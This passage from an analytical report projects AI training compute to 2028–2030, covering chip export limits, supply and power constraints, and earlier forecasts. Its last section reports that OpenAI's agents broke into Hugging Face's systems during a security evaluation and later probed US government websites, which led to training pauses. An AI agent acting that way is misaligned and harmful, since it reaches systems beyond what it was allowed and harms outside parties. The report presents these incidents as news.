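Finance may become the next limit. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. In June, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can borrow to spend more, but they can't fund 70% annual growth in spending from their own income for much longer.

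Production was more likely than finance to be the limit in late 2026, though the evidence doesn't establish a single binding constraint. Demand for chips still exceeded supply in November, and rental prices had risen earlier in the year, so buyers evidently had money for more chips than they could get. Within production, memory is the most likely bottleneck, but Epoch AI's component estimates end with 2025. The doubling of TPU shipments shows that one designer could still obtain many more components in a single quarter, perhaps partly at other designers' expense.

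### Export limits and the chips sold to China

The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips to China using a measure called Total Processing Performance, which works for every number format. It is a chip's dense peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, for the format that gives the highest result. Epoch AI's price-performance figures use the same measure. The H100 scores about 15,800.

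The first version of the rules, from October 2022, restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more and also had fast connections to other chips. The A100 scores about 5,000. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed but had slower connections. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection requirement, so both chips were restricted based on their throughput alone. It also set lower limits for chips with a high score relative to their size, since a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones.

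NVIDIA then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. The sales estimates from Epoch AI show how much this reduced the arithmetic in each chip:

| Chip | Score | When NVIDIA could sell it | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2,400 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 963,000 in 2024 | 144,000 in 2024 |

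The H20s sold in 2024 cost $11.6 billion, at about $12,000 each. The same money would have bought around 410,000 H100s at that year's price, with nearly three times the total throughput of the H20s. Without the H20, the measured worldwide average price-performance for the second quarter of 2024 would have been about 8% higher.

The score doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it trails the H100 by much less when generating text than when training. The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 even though its score was well below the limit of 4,800, so the throughput limit can't have been the reason. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA planned to sell the H200 in China in 2026. The H200 has the same score as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit, so any sale depends on government permission.

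According to Epoch AI, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and roughly what Colossus 1 had in September 2024.

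## Projecting the compute of future runs

A forecaster can project the compute of the largest training run at a future date by extending the past growth in training compute or by estimating what the hardware expected by then could supply. For October 2028, the first method gives about 9e28 FLOP and the second about 3e28 FLOP.

### The growth trend and its parts

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the annual rate. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the low end of that interval and 216-fold at the high end.

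The growth rate also depends on which models and years are included. In 2024 Epoch AI compared several groups of models and recommended four- to fivefold growth a year as the baseline for forecasts, before allowing for bottlenecks. An Epoch AI series that starts in 2010 and includes image models gives 4.4-fold growth a year. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the central estimates imply only 3.9-fold growth a year.

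To find out where the growth came from, Epoch AI took frontier models released since 2018 and fitted a separate exponential trend to each of three quantities. It then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to get the intervals:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
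| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | – |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the three factors multiply. The share for the number of chips is ln 1.69 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) ≈ 0.41.

Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.65-fold a year, lower than the direct figure of 4.17. Developers don't report the same facts about every model, so each trend comes from a slightly different sample. For the models with all three facts, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct figure.

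Utilisation could be a fourth factor, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample and the effect were both small. Only 22 of the models had a utilisation estimate, and among those it rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for 7% of the growth. A forecaster should leave it out too. Extending that trend from 35% in mid-2025 would give 48% by October 2028, but utilisation can also fall, as Beam's 18% on recent chips shows.

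The breakdown depends somewhat on the sample. When Epoch AI used the five largest models at a time instead of ten, the share of growth from the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in chip throughput from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold. Epoch AI found no significant difference in the overall trend when it changed the number of models.

Separating the factors helps because their growth depends on different things. Better chips depend on engineering, more chips depend on money and electricity, and run length has the ceiling of roughly nine months described earlier. If runs stopped getting longer and the other factors kept growing at the same rates, training compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year on these figures, down from 4.17-fold.

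### Two estimates for October 2028

The extrapolation starts from Grok 4, the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP in July 2025. October 2028 is 3.25 years later:

5e26 × 5^3.25 ≈ 9.3e28 FLOP

Fourfold annual growth would give 4.5e28 FLOP, and sixfold growth would give 1.7e29. The starting point is also uncertain. If Grok 4 used only 1.7e26 FLOP, the low end of the estimate's threefold margin, fivefold annual growth would give 3.2e28.

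The supply method applies the budget identity to a site that isn't open yet. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents from January 2028. If one run used all of them for nine months at 35% utilisation, it would finish at the start of October:

3.7e6 × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.35 × (274 × 86,400 s) ≈ 3.0e28 FLOP

The trend is about three times higher. The gap is no larger than the uncertainty in Grok 4's compute alone, so the two methods don't contradict each other. But they do show what a developer would have to do to stay on the trend. The next table changes the supply estimate, with the run still ending in October:

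| Change to the Hyperion run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0e28 |
| FP4 training, 1.5 times as fast as BF16 | 4.5e28 |
| Adding Meta's Prometheus site, with 1.0 million H100-equivalents | 3.9e28 |
| FP4 and Prometheus together | 5.8e28 |
| Site ready three months late | 2.0e28 |
| Half of the time spent on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation | 1.9e28 |
| Rubin chips, training in BF16 | 1.4e28 |
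| A third of the site | 1.0e28 |
| A run of 90 days | 1.0e28 |

The FP4 row uses the speed-up that Hu measured with NVIDIA's software. There is no public list of Hyperion's chips, but a site filled with Rubin chips would have less than half the BF16 throughput that the calculation assumes. Each Rubin chip counts as nearly nine H100-equivalents but is only about four times as fast as an H100 in BF16.

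Training a model across several sites would help some developers more than Meta. Epoch AI projects that by January 2028 there will be 2.0 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, 1.0 million in Abilene, Texas, and 1.6 million at two Fairwater sites that OpenAI shares with Microsoft. These total 4.6 million, more than Meta's Hyperion site would have. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, according to Epoch AI, but those clusters may have been much closer together than Texas and the Emirates.

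The most likely reason for a smaller run is that the developer also needs its compute for other work. Epoch AI describes the power used for AI as split about equally between training, experiments and serving users, which is the basis for the one-third row. A developer can keep its largest site for training by moving the other work to smaller ones, but this becomes harder when customers want more than the company can serve. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

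Under the original assumptions, a run of 9.3e28 FLOP would need about 11.4 million H100-equivalents for the full nine months. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecast that its data-centre capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Twelve gigawatts would power about 11 million H100-equivalents at the 1,100 watts each that its 2025 fleet needed, and more with newer chips. A run on the trend would therefore take most or all of one leading developer's computing power for nine months, unless low-precision training made the chips much faster.

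Based on these figures, a working range for the largest run to finish by October 2028 is 1e28 to 1e29 FLOP. The trend projection is near the top of that range because staying on trend requires several favourable conditions to hold at once.

### Matching the dates

A data centre's opening date is the earliest date a run there can start, but extrapolated training compute refers to a finished model. Comparing the two as if they were the same date can hide a large gap between the hardware and the trend. Hyperion should open in January 2028 and could supply 3.0e28 FLOP in a nine-month run. The trend reaches almost the same figure, 2.8e28 FLOP, in the month the site opens, but it grows another 3.3-fold by the time the run could finish.

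Epoch AI's trend uses release dates, which adds another delay because developers test models and often train them further after the main run. If Meta released the Hyperion model three months after finishing it, in January 2029, the trend figure would be 1.4e29 FLOP, nearly five times the supply estimate.

The same comparison can be made for November 2026, which has already arrived. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 gives about 4.3e27 FLOP for a model released that month. Colossus 2 was due to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July. A single run using all of them for four months at 35% utilization would have reached about 4.0e27 FLOP, but the site also had other users, including Anthropic. A developer with several sites could have reached the trend figure. None has published its training compute, so outsiders don't know whether the frontier is still on the trend.

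### Cotra's 2020 forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might match human abilities by comparing the compute this could require with the compute developers could afford. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion (in 2020 dollars) and each dollar to buy 4e17 FLOP. Multiplying the two gives 4e26 FLOP, close to the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

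Some of that accuracy was luck, because two errors offset each other. At $2 an hour, the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars. Cotra's spending figure was therefore too high for that run, and she underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy.

Her growth rates after 2025 look much too slow. She assumed that spending would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. At those rates, training compute grows 1.9-fold a year and reaches only about 3e27 FLOP by October 2028, a tenth of what Hyperion could supply.

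Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses calculations by John Crox to compare Cotra's forecast with what happened. It finds her spending and price assumptions fairly close. Her estimates of compute growth were too low because she left out the growth in run length, but her biggest error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would add about 30% a year to what each FLOP could achieve, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%.

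That error affects effective compute but not the number of FLOP in a training run. The forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, according to Alexander, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's figures. The lower number came mainly from the study of image models mentioned earlier. Cotra assumed that progress would be even slower on harder tasks, but later research found that it was faster, because researchers had already made the easy improvements on the image task.

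Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges. Ranges would have shown how much the result depended on algorithmic progress. A forecaster can test any projection this way, by varying each input across its plausible range and seeing which one changes the answer most.

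*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes Alexander's favourable view of the rest, arguing that the hard part is estimating how much compute human-level AI requires. This is a fair objection to the predicted date of such AI, but it doesn't change how accurate the compute forecast has been.

### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 under each of four limits. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could use about 10% to 40% of the available power or chips.

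| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Delays inside the cluster | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would be the first limit to bind. Its reasoning about power shows how the method works. A 2e29 run is about 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. By 2030 chips should do four times as much per watt, 8-bit formats should double that, and runs should last three times as long:

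27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 gigawatts. The factor of two for number format is optimistic because it assumes the full increase in peak throughput.

With four years left until the deadline, the study's assumption of fourfold annual growth already looks conservative compared with the current trend. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2e29 FLOP around the spring of 2029. The study assessed only technical feasibility, not whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

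Two later projections give similar costs. In a May 2025 report, Epoch AI modelled three scenarios for the hardware behind the largest run in 2030. The cluster cost $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI reduced the investment in the median and aggressive scenarios because its first drafts of them implied an unreasonable demand for electricity across the industry.

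Pilz, Rahman and colleagues extended the trends in their database of AI supercomputers to June 2030 and projected a system with 2 million chips that would cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. They expected chip production and investment to keep up, but thought that limited power might force developers to spread training runs over several locations. If the system's performance also follows their trend, growing 2.5-fold a year from that of Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, a nine-month run at 35% of peak throughput would use about 2e29 FLOP and finish in early 2031 at the soonest. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it would exceed 4e30 FLOP by then.

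### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, is the most detailed public forecast whose dates have begun to pass. Dean projected the world's supply of AI chips, then the share the leading developer would use, then how much of that share would go to training.

For example, he expected the leading developer to use 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents between July 2025 and February 2026, and to spend 40% of its compute on training:

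18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

At 30% utilisation over eight months, these would supply his figure of 4e27 FLOP. The forecast can be compared with later estimates:

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents produced by the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold |
| Leading developer's average stock in 2025 | 1.0 million | about 1 million (OpenAI) |
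| Leading developer's spending on compute in 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| H100-equivalents added by xAI in 2025 | 1.3 million | 0.4–0.5 million |
| Largest run by May 2025 | 1e27 FLOP | 4.6e26 (Grok 3, largest known) |
| Largest run by February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 (Grok 4, largest known) |

Dean forecast total supply and the leading developer's share of it very accurately. The spending forecast is a range because his tables give two different figures for 2025. The clear error on hardware was his figure for xAI's purchases, which he took from a company announcement.

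The forecast for training runs is harder to score. No known run comes near the forecast 4e27 FLOP, but Epoch AI notes that data on closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025. The 40% share is probably the weak point, because it covers all of a developer's training, including reinforcement learning, and Dean treated it as though it went into one model. Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If research uses half of the company's chips, final runs get about 5% of them. Replacing 40% with 5% in Dean's calculation gives 5e26 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. The match is partly a coincidence, since xAI trained Grok 4 and the 10% figure is for OpenAI, but it shows that an accurate chip forecast can still lead to an estimate of run size that is several times too high.

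Dean's next figure is 2e28 FLOP by March 2027. He assumes that the leading developer trains for a year on an average of 1.9 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI may well have that many available by now, but using them all for one model would differ sharply from its spending in 2024.

Dean also expected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027. Supply now looks likely to exceed that. Makers sold about 13 million in 2025, and if annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total sold will reach about 140 million by the end of 2027, though not all of them will be installed by then.

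Few newer forecasts exist. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projection of world AI compute to 2031, but it relies heavily on the AI 2027 supplement, so any agreement between the two isn't independent evidence. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expects the leading developers to keep increasing their compute about fourfold in 2026, then to run into the limits of total supply within a few years.

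### Reasons to expect slower growth

The ceiling on run length is the first reason, since longer runs supplied about a third of past growth.

Developers have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total production. They would reach the limit sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grew at the same pace.

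Higher spending would then have to make up the difference. AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year. If it is at that level in 2027 and the industry wants to quadruple the computing power it buys each year, while chips offer 49% more performance per dollar annually, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year and would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

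Spending shows no sign of slowing yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Companies whose revenue is growing this fast can outbid other chip users for some time.

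Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) argues that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably continue to 2030. According to the report, the trend could change if investor sentiment or regulation shifts, if chips or energy run short, or if developers change how they build AI, such as by automating much of the research. The last of these could speed growth up.

Developers could also increase the compute of final runs without adding chips, by giving those runs more than a tenth of their research compute, training in lower precision or combining sites. But they can make each of these gains only once. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a doubling of throughput from a new number format keeps a developer on the trend for 5.2 months. Raising the share of chips given to a run from 10% to 40% does so for about ten months.

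The case for a slowdown before 2030 seems stronger, because the arguments against it rest on one-off gains or on revenue growth that would soon make AI a large part of the world economy. The timing of a slowdown is very uncertain. If compute kept growing fivefold a year until January 2028 and growth then fell to 2.5-fold, the current growth rate of chip sales, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be about 4e29 FLOP instead of 3.5e30. That is still twice what Epoch AI estimated in 2024 would be feasible.

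### Returns to pretraining

Hardware limits how large a run a developer can do, but the developer may choose a smaller one, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. It will do a much larger pretraining run only if the resulting model is sufficiently better than what the same chips could produce in other ways.

Recent progress has come largely from reasoning training. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This comparison doesn't hold compute constant, so it can't show that further pretraining no longer improves models, but it helps explain why developers have moved compute towards reinforcement learning.

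Dean forecast that post-training would take 40% of the leading developer's training compute in 2024, 60% in 2026 and 95% by late 2027, when the company would do no large pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning gets fewer FLOP than pretraining from the same chip-hours, so a developer could use far more hardware than it did for its last model but report a smaller increase in training compute.

A shortage of data could also reduce the returns on more compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 3.0e28 FLOP from Hyperion would train a dense model with 16 trillion parameters on 320 trillion tokens. At the ratio Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the same compute would require about 440 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030, including repeated passes and images, audio and video. A shortage is therefore possible by 2028 but far from certain.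 A developer short of text could generate synthetic data, which also takes compute.

### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also stop a run for safety reasons. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic had called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Within three months, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training.

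In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

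A broader pause came in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Forecasters therefore have no restart date to use in their projections.

Short pauses hardly change a compute projection. If the release date is fixed, losing two weeks of a nine-month run reduces its training compute by 5%. If the run finishes two weeks late instead, its compute is unchanged, and the frontier falls about 6% behind a trend of fivefold growth a year. The August pauses also affected reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, two idle weeks remove less than a third as much training compute as they would at 35%.

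A six-month halt would put the frontier behind the trend by a factor of 2.2, but some of that gap might close afterwards. Data centres under construction would keep receiving chips during the halt, so the next run could start on a much larger cluster. The effect would last longer if the halt led investors to delay new sites or governments to limit the size of runs. A forecaster can treat such a halt as a separate scenario with its own probability, because past growth rates contain almost no information about how often one will happen.
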